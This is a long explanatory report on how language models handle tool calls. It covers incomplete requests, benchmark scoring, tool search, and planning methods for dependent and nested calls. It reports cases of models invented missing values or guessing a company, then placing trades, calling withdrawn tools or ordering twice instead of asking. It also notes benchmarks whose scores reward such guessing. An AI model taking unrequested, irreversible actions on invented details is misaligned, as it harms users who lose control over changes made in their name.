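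The effect of even a small guess can remain after the user supplies the missing detail. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company, and the model added Apple. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added it but left Apple on the list.

Under the scoring guide in *UniACE* (2026), a model can ask for an unstated value, use a reasonable default or infer the value correctly from the context. It fails if it invents a value or silently assumes a critical one.

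### The same request, complete and incomplete

The function-calling leaderboard BFCL also includes 800 scripted conversations with simulated services, such as a trading account, a file system and the controls of a car. In 200 of them, the missing-parameter category, the user leaves out a required value on one turn. In another 200, the missing-function category, a required tool is unavailable for one turn. The next turn supplies the missing value or tool. Under BFCL's task definition, the model should respond to the incomplete turn by asking for what it lacks or replying in words, without calling a tool.

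Each of these conversations is an altered copy of a complete one. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) paired each copy with its original, so the same request appears at the same point with and without everything the model needs. They kept 223 pairs in which the user wants something changed, such as an order placed or a file moved. A value is missing in 107 of these and a tool in 116. They set aside another 134 pairs in which the request required only a lookup or a login. A model that never changed anything would have scored 100% on those.

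For each pair, Liu and Han recorded whether the model attempted a call that would change the simulated world. Lookups do not count as attempts, but an order that the simulator rejects does, because the model still tried to place it. The score is a balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two halves of each pair:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{attempt} \mid \text{information present}] + \Pr[\text{no attempt} \mid \text{information removed}]\Big).$$

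A model that always acts scores 1 on the first term and 0 on the second, and a model that always asks scores the reverse, so both average 50%. Any model that acts with probability $q$ regardless of what it has been told also scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. To do better, a model has to distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones.

| Model | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy | Official score, incomplete items |
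|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 22.9 |

GPT-5.4 has the best decision accuracy but ranks sixth of seven on BFCL's official score for the same items. Qwen3.6-27B ranks first on the official score and fifth on decision accuracy. GPT-5.4's lead in decision accuracy is uncertain, because it came first only 77.8% of the time when Liu and Han repeatedly redrew the test items at random. The models differ more in how often they hold back on incomplete turns, where GPT-5.4 tried to change something 22% of the time and Gemma 4 E4B 48% of the time.

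When models acted without the information they needed, they almost always supplied a plausible value. Only 1.4% of their state-changing calls on turns with missing information contained an empty string or a marker such as "TBD", so a harness that checks for blank fields would miss nearly all of these calls.

But some of the attempts were reasonable. In 27 pairs, the user also asked for something that did not depend on the missing detail or tool, such as engaging the parking brake when the tool for locking the doors was missing. A model without the tool for moving a file can also copy the file and delete the original. Crediting such steps raises the models' accuracy by 2.9 to 5.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 still ranks first.

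When models held back, they usually asked for the missing information or reported that the tool was unavailable. Liu and Han had a language model read the replies, and it found one or the other in 86.5% of them. In about half of the turns where they held back, the models looked something up first. When the request to buy shares didn't name the company, Qwen3.8-Max checked the account and the watchlist and worked out that the order would use $15,000 of a $16,000 balance. It then declined to guess the symbol for a trade it could not reverse.

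### Why the official score ignores the decision

BFCL's scorer runs a reference sequence of calls alongside the model's and compares the results after each turn. On the turn with missing information, the reference contains no calls, so the scorer skips that turn. The benchmark's developers added a test for unwanted calls on this turn in October 2024 but removed it eight days later, explaining that they would assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

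That is reasonable to measure, but the score gives no credit for asking. The simulated user follows a script and cannot answer questions. The model fails the item if it asks again on a later turn where the reference makes a call. A guess affects the score only through its lasting effects.

The share purchase shows how arbitrary the results can be. The script names Apple on the second turn. Qwen3.6-27B had already guessed Apple and placed the order, and it failed because it made no call on that turn. In a separate run, Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, and it ordered shares under a symbol that does not exist. The simulator rejected the order, nothing changed, and GPT-5.4 went on to pass.

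That run was part of an experiment that added a short prompt telling GPT-5.4 to act immediately when it had enough information, and not to ask questions or refuse. With the prompt, the model acted on more of the complete turns (97.8%, up from 83.4%) but held back on fewer of the incomplete ones (65.9%, down from 78.0%). These changes almost cancelled out, so decision accuracy rose by only 1.1 points (95% interval −2.5 to +4.8). The official score rose by 13.5 points in the missing-parameter category, 16.0 in the missing-function category and 23.5 on the complete versions.

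Liu and Han examined the 83 items that went from fail to pass. In about 55% of them, GPT-5.4 had originally asked for information, received it, and then stopped calling tools on a later turn, but it carried on with the added prompt. So part of its low official score reflects a real weakness in finishing tasks. However, the prompt urged action, forbade questions and forbade refusals, and the experiment cannot separate those effects.

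The opposite instruction, to ask before changing anything if information was missing, raised Gemma 4 31B's decision accuracy by 4.5 points. The model held back on 70.9% of incomplete turns, up from 59.2%, and still acted on 95.1% of complete ones. Its official score barely changed in the missing-parameter category and fell in the other three, so a developer who chose between prompts by that score would reject the one that led to better decisions.

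### Missing values and missing tools

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, independently noticed the skipped turn and studied 26 models on the same BFCL categories. They sort a model's outputs into four classes: calling a tool, asking, refusing and requesting confirmation. A missing value calls for asking and a missing tool for refusing. Their measure, Gold Action Recall, is the share of conversations in which the required class appears at least once:

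$$\text{GAR} = \Pr[a^{\star} \in E],$$

where $a^{\star}$ is the required class and $E$ is the set of classes the model produces on any turn. If passing required the right kind of action, the pass rate could never exceed GAR. Where it does, the scorer is passing conversations in which the model never took that action.

| Model | Value missing: asks | Value missing: passes | Tool missing: refuses | Tool missing: passes |
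|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.5 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5 | 62.5 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 73.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5 | 74.5 | 17.0 | 76.5 |

The xLAM-2 models, trained specially for tool calling, have the highest pass rates in the table and seldom ask or refuse. In one conversation, the user wanted to buy Tesla shares while the order tool was unavailable. xLAM-2-8b looked up the account and the share price, then called the unavailable tool with correct arguments. When the tool became available again on the next turn, the model placed a duplicate order.

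Zhao and colleagues report that 92.3% of 78 audited missing-function failures by xLAM-2-8b follow this pattern, but both raters were language models. The appendix appears to list only 48 such cases for xLAM, so some of the 78 probably involve other models. It also labels the pattern as the withheld tool having "fired late", which might include calls made after the benchmark restored the tool. Liu and Han found that only 5 of 343 world-changing attempts on missing-function turns named the removed tool. They tested seven models, none of them xLAM, so both findings may be right.

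Most general-purpose models are much more likely to ask for a missing value than to refuse when a tool is missing. When a user told Qwen3-8B to fill a car's tank without giving an amount, it asked how many litres. When the user wanted the tank filled and the engine started but the fuelling tool was missing, it started the engine without mentioning the fuel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking for a detail resembles ordinary conversation, whereas refusing requires the model to check its list of tools and override a trained habit of producing a call.

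Published training data partly supports this idea. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify samples from several tool-use datasets. In two of them, about 87% of the responses carried out the request directly and at most 3.2% declined it. APIGen-MT, the data project behind the xLAM-2 models, has even fewer refusals, at 0.4%. However, 26.5% of the responses in its public release ask the user for something, yet xLAM-2-8b rarely asks. A shortage of examples could therefore explain why xLAM-2-8b seldom refuses, but not why it seldom asks.

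Part of the difference comes from how Zhao and colleagues label replies. Their classifier matches particular wording and counts a reply that both declines and asks as a refusal. This may explain why GPT-5.4 appears to ask so rarely. Liu and Han found that it attempted a world-changing call on only 11.4% of missing-parameter turns, so it seldom guessed. By their measure, missing tools are still harder than missing values for all seven models, but the gap in decision accuracy is only 0.9 to 7.6 points.

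### Is the scorer or the model at fault?

Zhao and colleagues mainly blame the models, which they call miscalibrated because they choose the wrong kind of action for the situation. Liu and Han blame what the scorer rewards. The two explanations are compatible, and each paper contains evidence for the other's. Liu and Han's best model still acted on 22% of incomplete turns, which is a model failure under any scorer. Zhao and colleagues' pass rates for xLAM show that the official score can hide such failures.

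The scorer cannot directly cause a model's choices, because the model never sees the score during the test. Models of similar size also behave very differently under the same scorer. Hammer-2.1-7B, another tool specialist, asked for the missing value in 0.5% of conversations, compared with 84.0% for Qwen3-8B. The scorer could plausibly have an indirect effect if developers train or select models to do well on BFCL, and Liu and Han's prompt experiment shows that this pressure would favour acting over asking. Neither paper tests whether it has shaped any particular model.

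An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that unwarranted calls do sometimes lead to failures later. The researchers removed suspect calls on the incomplete turn only and inserted a fixed sentence saying that the assistant could not yet proceed. Pass rates rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and category, by up to 13 points. Developers could not use this method in a real application, because it relies on the benchmark to mark which turn is incomplete. When the researchers instead withdrew the first suspect call wherever it occurred and told the model to answer without a tool, pass rates fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. For the open models, most of these interruptions came on turns where a call was the right action.

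The papers also differ on whether a model should pause for approval when no details are missing. GPT-5.4 held back on 37 of Liu and Han's 223 complete turns, in which the user had already given every detail, in some cases to ask for approval before a purchase. Liu and Han count this as an error. But in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the written policy requires the customer's explicit consent before every change to the database. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 obtained it every time, while Qwen3-14B did so before 28.8% of its changes to airline bookings. GPT-5.4 was also the judge in this comparison, so its own perfect record deserves some caution. Because the rules differ between tasks, a model has to be told whether to ask for approval.

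### Choosing among several responses

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) used 3,652 questions to test which of four responses a model chooses: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, or saying that the available tools cannot answer. The questions all need outside data, so a direct answer is always wrong. To create cases with a missing detail or tool, a language model removed one required value from a question or wrote a related question that the tool could not answer. For open models, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the four prepared responses.

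The results come from an earlier generation of models but show the same imbalance between asking and declining. When a question had a missing value, Qwen 2.5 72B chose the follow-up question 64% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B called a tool 95% of the time. When no suitable tool was available, Qwen declined only 4% of the time. It asked for more information in 46% of those cases, although no answer from the user would have helped, and chose a tool call in 37%.

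Training improved the balance, but it also made models worse at cases where they should have gone ahead. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and bad responses. The model then correctly declined to make a call 66% of the time, up from 17%, but when a call was the right choice, it made one only 77% of the time, down from 97%. Similarly, Yamin and colleagues trained small models to recognise when a decision lacked necessary information, and those models then made worse decisions when the information was complete. Using one model to check for gaps and a second to make the decision gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models tested.

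A model that decides to ask must also ask something useful. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, studied this with professional writing tasks. They showed the model the goal and the facts but hid the usual procedure and the required form of the output. The model could put up to five questions to a simulated user, who knew the hidden part. During training, a question $q_t$ earned

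$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(q_t) \cap \mathcal{H} \neq \varnothing, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $A(q_t)$ is the set of sentences the simulated user would draw on to answer and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hidden sentences. A question therefore earned the reward only if it brought out something the model had not been shown.

GPT-4o wrote the final text in every case, and a judge checked it against a list of requirements. With questions from Qwen-2.5-7B, the text met 50% of the requirements before the model was trained and 65% after. Training the same model to imitate artificial conversations instead lowered the score to 46%. In one respect, these tasks are harder than filling in a missing argument, because no schema lists what the model needs to find out. But the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, and there are no tools, so the experiment cannot show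 whether a model would ask for something it could have looked up.

### Looking up, asking and declining together

When2Call has no separate option for looking up a missing value, and Zhao and colleagues place lookups and final actions in the same class. BFCL lets a model look something up before it asks, but Liu and Han score only whether it tries to change something. Of these studies, Lu and colleagues' comes closest to offering all the responses in one setting. They edited tool-use conversations to create five situations, in which the model should carry out the request, ask the user, look up a value, decline, or stop because the task is finished. The model sees the tools and the conversation and can respond in any way.

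Each lookup case replaces an identifier in the original request with a description. For example, a request for the details of order ORD-55821 becomes a request about the blue standing desk bought on 3 March. The edited version also adds a tool that searches orders by product and date, so the request now takes two nested calls instead of one.

Lu and colleagues compared 300 of these cases with versions in which the identifier was present. Qwen3-8B chose the lookup 75.2% of the time when it needed one, and selected the right final tool 96.9% of the time when it already had the identifier. In a similar comparison where only the user had the missing value, it asked for it 65% of the time. Its written reasoning identified the gap in 95% of those responses, so the model did not always ask for the value even when its reasoning had identified it as missing.

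In one example, a user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but had not given a phone number. The model decided in its reasoning to ask for the number, but then called the tool with +1234567890. Among responses where the model noticed in its reasoning that something was missing and decided to ask or take another step first, 17.4% still went straight to the final tool. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing and doing in hidden states, but here the model writes out the correct decision in its reasoning.

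These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and each situation has a single correct response. In the lookup cases, a search tool is always available and returns exactly one matching record. Lu and colleagues do not test what a model does when the search returns several matches, such as two blue desks, or when it could look up a value that the user would know more reliably. In those cases it may be best to search first and then ask the user to choose from the results.

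## How does a model find the next tool and put dependent calls in order?

In Lu and colleagues' lookup cases, the tool that could supply the missing identifier was always in the model's context. An assistant connected to a company's systems may have hundreds of tools, too many to describe in every request, so it has to find the right tool before calling it. It also has to work out the order of the calls, because the tool that answers the user's question often has to run last.

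### Finding a tool that is not in the context

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from late 2025, gives the example of five MCP services, including GitHub and Slack. Their 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts.

One remedy is retrieval, in which software compares the request with every tool description and shows the model only the closest matches. Users and tool developers often use different words, so ToolDreamer, a system covered in Xu and colleagues' survey of tool use, generates a description of an ideal tool and searches with that. In nested tasks, a single search based on the request's wording could easily miss a tool the model needs. For example, a request to move a meeting with the head of sales doesn't mention the staff directory needed to identify that person.

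With tool search, the model searches for tools itself and can search again when it discovers that something else is missing. In the process described in Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the developer submits every definition but marks most of them as deferred, so the context at first holds only the search tool and any tools not deferred. When the model needs another tool, it writes either a text pattern or a query in ordinary words. Anthropic's servers run the search and add the full definitions of the matching tools to the context so the model can call them. By default, a search returns up to five tools from a catalogue of at most 10,000. In OpenAI's version, a model that expects to need several groups of tools for one task can load them in a single search.

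Anthropic compared the two arrangements for a library of more than 50 tools. With every definition loaded, the context held about 77,000 tokens before work began. With tool search, it held about 8,700, including the three to five definitions the model had found. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, although these figures give 89%. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

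OpenAI found that tool search cut token use by 47% with no change in accuracy on 250 tasks with 36 MCP services connected, VentureBeat reported when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. The reduction is probably smaller than Anthropic's because OpenAI counted all the tokens used in a task, while Anthropic counted only those in the context at the start.

A shorter list of tools can improve accuracy because models confuse tools with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a study of planning methods, examined 20 questions that its system answered correctly with two tools but not with seven. The system misused a tool in 17 of them, for example by looking for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes and so gain less from a shorter list, which would fit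 the smaller improvement for Opus 4.5 and the lack of one for GPT-5.4.

Tool search adds a step before the first call, and Anthropic sees less benefit for libraries of fewer than ten tools. Search also depends on how developers name their tools. A tool called `query_slack` matches fewer requests than one called `search_slack_messages`. If the search misses a tool that exists, the model has to proceed as if the tool were missing, and it may decline or guess unnecessarily.

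### One step at a time

The simplest approach is for the model to choose only the next call. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model write a thought, such as "I need to search x, find y, then find z", and then an action, such as a Wikipedia search. The model received the result as an observation before writing its next thought. A thought has no effect outside the model, but the model reads it when producing its next output.

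This suits tasks in which one result determines the next query. HotpotQA is a set of questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia articles. One of them asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model cannot look up the actress's career until a search has returned her name. If the first search finds nothing, the model can try another.

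The written thoughts seem to matter less than seeing the results of calls. PaLM-540B, a large Google model, answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly when it wrote thoughts and 25.7% when it only acted. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, and traced ReAct's performance there to worked examples that closely resembled the test task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, made the results worse. This criticism applies to the interleaved reasoning and does not show that seeing a result before choosing the next call is useless.

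The main cost is repetition, because the model receives the whole history again at every step. If the fixed prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $s$, then by a simplified form of the count in the ReWOO paper, $k$ steps need

$$kP + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,s$$

input tokens. With $P = 1{,}000$, $s = 500$ and $k = 5$, that is 10,000 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Prompt caching, which lets a service reuse its earlier processing of unchanged text, makes the repetition cheaper than it was in 2023.

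ReAct typically fails by repeating itself or stopping too soon. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of its wrong answers on HotpotQA and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, gave GPT-3.5 a task that required looking up eight films. With ReAct, it answered before looking up all eight in about 85% of cases. Liu and Han found that a much newer model, GPT-5.4, also sometimes stopped too soon. It obtained a missing detail and then stopped calling tools on a later turn.

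### Writing the whole plan first

In ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", a language model called the planner writes every step before any tool runs and marks each unknown value with a placeholder such as `#E1`. Worker software then runs the tools and replaces the placeholders with their results. A language model called the solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

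A problem in *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) shows how placeholders carry values forward. The task is to find the radius of a circle with half the area of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The plan has four calls, each with a label that later calls can refer to.

| Label | Call as the model writes it | Call as the software runs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `var_0` | `square_area(3.4)` | `square_area(3.4)` | 11.56 |
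| `var_1` | `divide($var_0.result$, 2)` | `divide(11.56, 2)` | 5.78 |
| `var_2` | `divide($var_1.result$, pi)` | `divide(5.78, pi)` | 1.840 |
| `var_3` | `sqrt($var_2.result$)` | `sqrt(1.840)` | 1.356 |

The model writes the second column without knowing any of the results. The software runs the first call and stores 11.56 under `var_0`. In the second call it finds the reference `$var_0.result$`, which means the output named `result` from the call labelled `var_0`, and puts 11.56 in its place. It then does the same for the last two calls, and the final result is the radius, about 1.36 feet.

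The plan uses `divide` twice, so the square root call identifies the quotient it needs by its unique label rather than by the tool's name. But the software cannot check whether the model chose the right label. If the model wrote `$var_1.result$` in the last call, the software would take the square root of 5.78 and return 2.404 without reporting an error. Basu and colleagues report that models often had trouble assigning labels and passing them on, and that two larger models scored higher on NESTFUL with ReAct than with a plan written in advance.

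Planning in advance saves tokens because the number of model calls does not grow with the number of steps. In the five-step example above, the planner and solver would together read at most about $2P + ks = 4{,}500$ tokens instead of 10,000. On six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average, and its average accuracy was 60.9%, compared with ReAct's 58.3%. The saving was largest on HotpotQA, partly because the prompt included six worked examples, which ReAct sent again at every step. Today's tool-calling interfaces do not need such examples.

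A fixed plan is weak because it relies on guesses about results. ReWOO would plan to look someone up on Wikipedia and then extract the person's age, but sometimes the retrieved text didn't include it. The method also fails when the model has little information about its surroundings. In one AlfWorld task, the model has to find a vase in a room full of drawers, shelves and cabinets and put it in a safe. It can't search the room while planning, so its plan has to cover every place the vase might be.

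Xu and colleagues also tested both methods with tools that always returned "No evidence found." On HotpotQA, ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. They interpret ReWOO's smaller drop as a sign of robustness, and ReWOO did avoid endless retries. But because the tools supplied no information, its remaining correct answers must have come from the model's own knowledge, and 13.2% is well below the 37.8% the same model scored without any tools.

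### Working backwards from the final call

In the wine task, the export tool runs last, and its parameters show what information the model must find before calling it. *Reverse Chain* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses this observation to work backwards from the final tool. Suppose a user asks for a meeting room for Jack from nine to ten. The model first picks the final tool, `BookRoom`, which needs a person's identifier, a room identifier, a start time and an end time. It then decides where to get each value. The request contains both times, the `Name2ID` tool can turn "Jack" into an identifier, and the `RecommendRoom` tool can suggest a free room.

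The model next fills in the arguments of these two tools in the same way, and here the request contains everything they need. If neither the request nor any tool can supply a value, the software asks the user. When every argument has a source, the software runs the calls in the reverse of the order they were planned, so `BookRoom` runs last.

Zhang and colleagues tested Reverse Chain with GPT-3.5 on 1,550 generated tasks. It planned 92.1% of them correctly, compared with 70.1% for ReAct and 87.2% for step-by-step planning with worked examples. On the 59 most deeply nested tasks, the figures were 86.4%, 45.8% and 66.1%. Reverse Chain starts from the goal, so the model is unlikely to forget the final step, such as making a booking. In a sample of 500 tasks, it left out the final tool or chose the wrong one 20 times, compared with 91 times for ReAct, which accounts for most of the difference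 between the two methods.

The test was easier than real use, because each prompt listed only the tools that the task required. Accuracy also depended heavily on the details of the method. When the model filled in one argument at a time instead of all of them together, accuracy fell to 74.2%. For example, when asked for a flight from London to Los Angeles, it entered London as both the departure point and the destination. When the prompt omitted the other tools while the model looked for values in the request, accuracy fell to 38.7%, because the model would enter "Jack" as the identifier instead of looking up the identifier.

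The method needs a separate model output for each tool whose arguments it fills in, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes more model calls than the alternatives. It adds a tool call only when that call supplies an argument, so it would leave out a step that must come first but passes nothing on, such as saving a document before closing the program. It also needs one clear final call, which a request like "find out why sales fell" does not have.

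### Running independent calls together

In the meeting-room example, looking up Jack and finding a free room do not depend on each other, so the two calls could run at the same time. Kim and colleagues designed LLMCompiler to take advantage of this. As in ReWOO, a planner writes the calls with placeholders, which define a dependency graph. As soon as the results a call needs are available, a second component fills in the real values and sends the call to an executor, which runs all the calls it receives in parallel. If the results are not enough to answer the user, the system sends them back to the planner, which writes a new set of calls.

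One test question for LLMCompiler asks whether Florida or New York spends more on healthcare, counting public and private spending. Answering it takes four searches, two additions and a comparison. OpenAI's parallel calling, as it worked in 2023, needed three model outputs because the model needed the results of each batch of calls before it could write the next. LLMCompiler planned all seven calls in a single output.

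The time saved depends on how much of the work is parallel. Let $p_i$ be the time the model takes to write call $i$ and $e_i$ the time the tool takes to run it. For $N$ independent calls,

$$T_{\text{ReAct}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i + e_i), \qquad T_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i + \max_i e_i.$$

The second method can be up to $N$ times as fast if the tools are slow and planning is quick, but it gains almost nothing if planning takes most of the time. In the film task, eight parallel lookups made LLMCompiler 3.7 times as fast as ReAct, at 5.5 seconds instead of 20.5. Planning and writing the answer took 3.5 of those 5.5 seconds, and every batch had to wait for its slowest lookup. In a strict chain such as the poster problem, no two calls can overlap, so any saving comes from fewer model outputs.

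On 113 questions with mixed dependencies, GPT-4 Turbo took an average of 16.7 seconds with LLMCompiler and 35.9 seconds with ReAct. LLMCompiler also cost less than a quarter as much. Accuracy was almost identical, at 89.4% with LLMCompiler and 89.1% with ReAct. Kim and colleagues found only three planning errors, such as giving a call the wrong identifier and so connecting the graph incorrectly. Most of the other failures came from the tools, such as a maths tool (itself a language model) that mishandled units.

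With GPT-4, LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct in WebShop, a simulated online shop, taking 26.7 seconds compared with 19.9. But it bought a suitable item 55.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for ReAct, because it opened all ten products that a search returned, while ReAct tended to choose one too early. So part of LLMCompiler's advantage came from more thorough exploration, which a step-by-step agent could also do, though more slowly.

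The graph shows only the dependencies the planner writes down. If two calls change the same record and neither uses the other's result, a system that orders calls only by their placeholders may run them at the same time and leave the record in the wrong state. The executor in *Small agents should know what their tools do* avoids this by also ordering calls that affect the same resource.

### Nested functions in one answer or several

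All four methods leave the intermediate calculations to the tools. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model has to do them itself, using chains of one-line Python functions. In one chain, `lamp` adds 2 to its input, `door` adds 3 to the output of `lamp`, and `bell` adds 1 to the output of `door`.

To find `bell(4)`, a model had to work out that `lamp(4)` is 6, `door(4)` is 9 and `bell(4)` is 10. In the one-answer condition, it had to give the final value immediately, in at most eight tokens, so it could not write out its working. In the other condition, a program prompted the model for one level of the chain at a time, starting with `lamp(4)`. The program then replaced that function's line with the model's answer, prompted it for `door(4)`, and so on. The researchers tested 11 open models with 7 to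 32 billion parameters on 200 chains at each depth and scored only the final answer.

With a single function, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. At depth 8, the eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models solved 1% to 15% of the chains in one answer and 43% to 99% with one level per call. Using one level per call hardly helped the three OLMo-2 models, the weakest in the test, which went from 0–3% to 4–6%. At depth 2, the OLMo-2 models scored 43% to 72% in one answer and 37% to 59% with one level per call.

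Errors compound when each call uses the previous answer. If a model gets each call right with probability $q$, it solves a chain of eight calls with probability $q^8$. A score of 43% corresponds to $q \approx 0.90$ and a score of 99% to $q \approx 0.999$. The OLMo-2 models' score of 5% corresponds to $q \approx 0.69$, well below their accuracy on a single function, so they may have had trouble with prompts in which a value had replaced a function's line.

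Handling several levels per call did not help either. Four of the models could handle two or three levels in one answer at least 80% of the time. At depth 8, grouping levels this way reduced the number of calls from eight to three or four, but these models' accuracy was 24% to 51%, compared with 43% to 99% with one level per call.

The experiment separates putting the calls in order from working out their results, two tasks that "planning ahead" can combine. Giving the models the order, as in `bell(4) -> door(4) -> lamp(4)`, changed their one-answer accuracy by no more than 9 percentage points on average, so the main difficulty was carrying the values from one call to the next. ReAct and placeholder plans both avoid this difficulty because a tool computes each value. In the poster problem, a model writing a placeholder plan has to know that the square root comes last, but it doesn't have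 to know that the square root's argument is 1.840. The results therefore don't show that step-by-step calling is better than planning ahead.

The experiment provides little evidence about how models choose an order, because a program split the chains and the models never had to decide what came next. The models also ran without written reasoning, which would have let them record each value as they went. In a companion experiment with small models trained from scratch, the depth a model could manage in one answer followed the depth of its training examples rather than its number of layers, so a model's size does not fix that depth.

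### Choosing a method

As a rough comparison, the table shows the fewest model outputs each method needs to handle the meeting-room request if nothing goes wrong, including the reply to the user.

| Method | Model outputs | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4 | tasks where a result may change the plan |
| Placeholder plan | 2 | known steps and predictable results |
| Reverse Chain | 5 | one clear final action with several required arguments |
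| LLMCompiler | 2 | slow, independent calls where speed matters |

For a weekly report that always draws on the same three databases, a plan written in advance takes less compute, and a developer can check it before anything runs. If the databases are slow, a graph is better still. When a model is looking for the cause of a software fault, each result determines where to look next, so a plan longer than a step or two would mostly be wasted. Reverse Chain is harder to recommend as a complete method now, since its results come from GPT-3.5 and it uses the most model outputs. Its first step is still a useful check in any method, because the model can compare the calls it has made with the one that would fulfil the request before it finishes.

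The methods also combine well. LLMCompiler answered questions like the Corliss Archer one by planning one search, reading the result and then planning the next. It was right 26.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for a version of ReAct instructed not to loop or stop early. ADaPT, another system in Xu and colleagues' survey, instead carries out steps directly and breaks a task down further only when a step fails. With either approach, the best place to stop and check the result is after a call whose outcome the model cannot predict, especially if the next call would change something. To cancel an order for a blue desk, for example, the model can search for the order and plan the cancellation only once it knows whether there is one match or two.

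## How can one tool call run inside another?

A plan with placeholders can carry a value from one call to the next, but it cannot add up a list of expenses or repeat a call for every name that a search returns. A program can do both, and in programmatic tool calling only its final output returns to the model's context. A subagent, a second model that the first one calls as a tool, likewise returns only its answer. Both methods save tokens by keeping intermediate results out of the first model's context, but the first model then cannot check those results.

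### Calling tools from a program

In an example from Anthropic, a user asks which members of an engineering team exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. One tool lists the team, another returns a person's expenses, and a third returns the budget for a given level of seniority. In simplified form, the model's program might read:

```
team = get_team_members("engineering")
for person in team:
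    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > limit:
        print(person["name"], spent, limit)
```

The expenses call takes its identifier from the team call and also runs inside the program, so it is nested in both senses.

According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the developer first marks the tools that programs may call. The model then submits its program to a code execution tool, and Anthropic runs it in a sandbox, a container isolated from other systems. When the program reaches `get_expenses`, it pauses, and the developer's application receives a request to run that tool. The application returns the expenses to the program, which stores them in a variable and continues. This happens at every call, without the model producing anything or reading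 the expenses. When the program ends, its printed output, here two or three names with their totals, enters the context, and the model answers the user.

If the application takes longer than about four minutes to return a result, the program receives an error, and the model typically tries again. Programmatic calls also do not support strict enforcement of a tool's schema, the safeguard that removed the invented fields in Ronacher's runs.

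Xingyao Wang and colleagues presented CodeAct, which has the model write code instead of JSON calls, in 2024, before Anthropic released its product. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, CodeAct raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20% and took 30% fewer turns. Hugging Face and Cloudflare have since released tools that work in a similar way. In OpenAI's version, described in *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript instead of Python. Each program starts with no memory of earlier programs and has no direct network access, so it can reach outside systems only through the tools. A running program cannot use tool search, so the model has to load the tools it needs beforehand.

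### What a program saves

Suppose a task takes 20 calls and each returns 2,000 tokens. As with ReAct, a model working step by step receives all the earlier results again at every step. For $n$ results of $r$ tokens each, it reads

$$r\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,r = 210 \times 2{,}000 = 420{,}000$$

tokens of results. A program that makes the same calls might print 300 tokens, plus a few hundred for the program itself.

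This example assumes the model makes one call at a time, the harness never trims old results and the service does no caching. It also leaves out the prompt, the schemas and the model's own text. If the 20 calls were independent, the model could request them all in one turn and read 40,000 tokens of results.

Anthropic's own measurements show much smaller savings.

| Test | Tokens or cost with programs | Performance with programs |
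|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens | not given for the same tasks |
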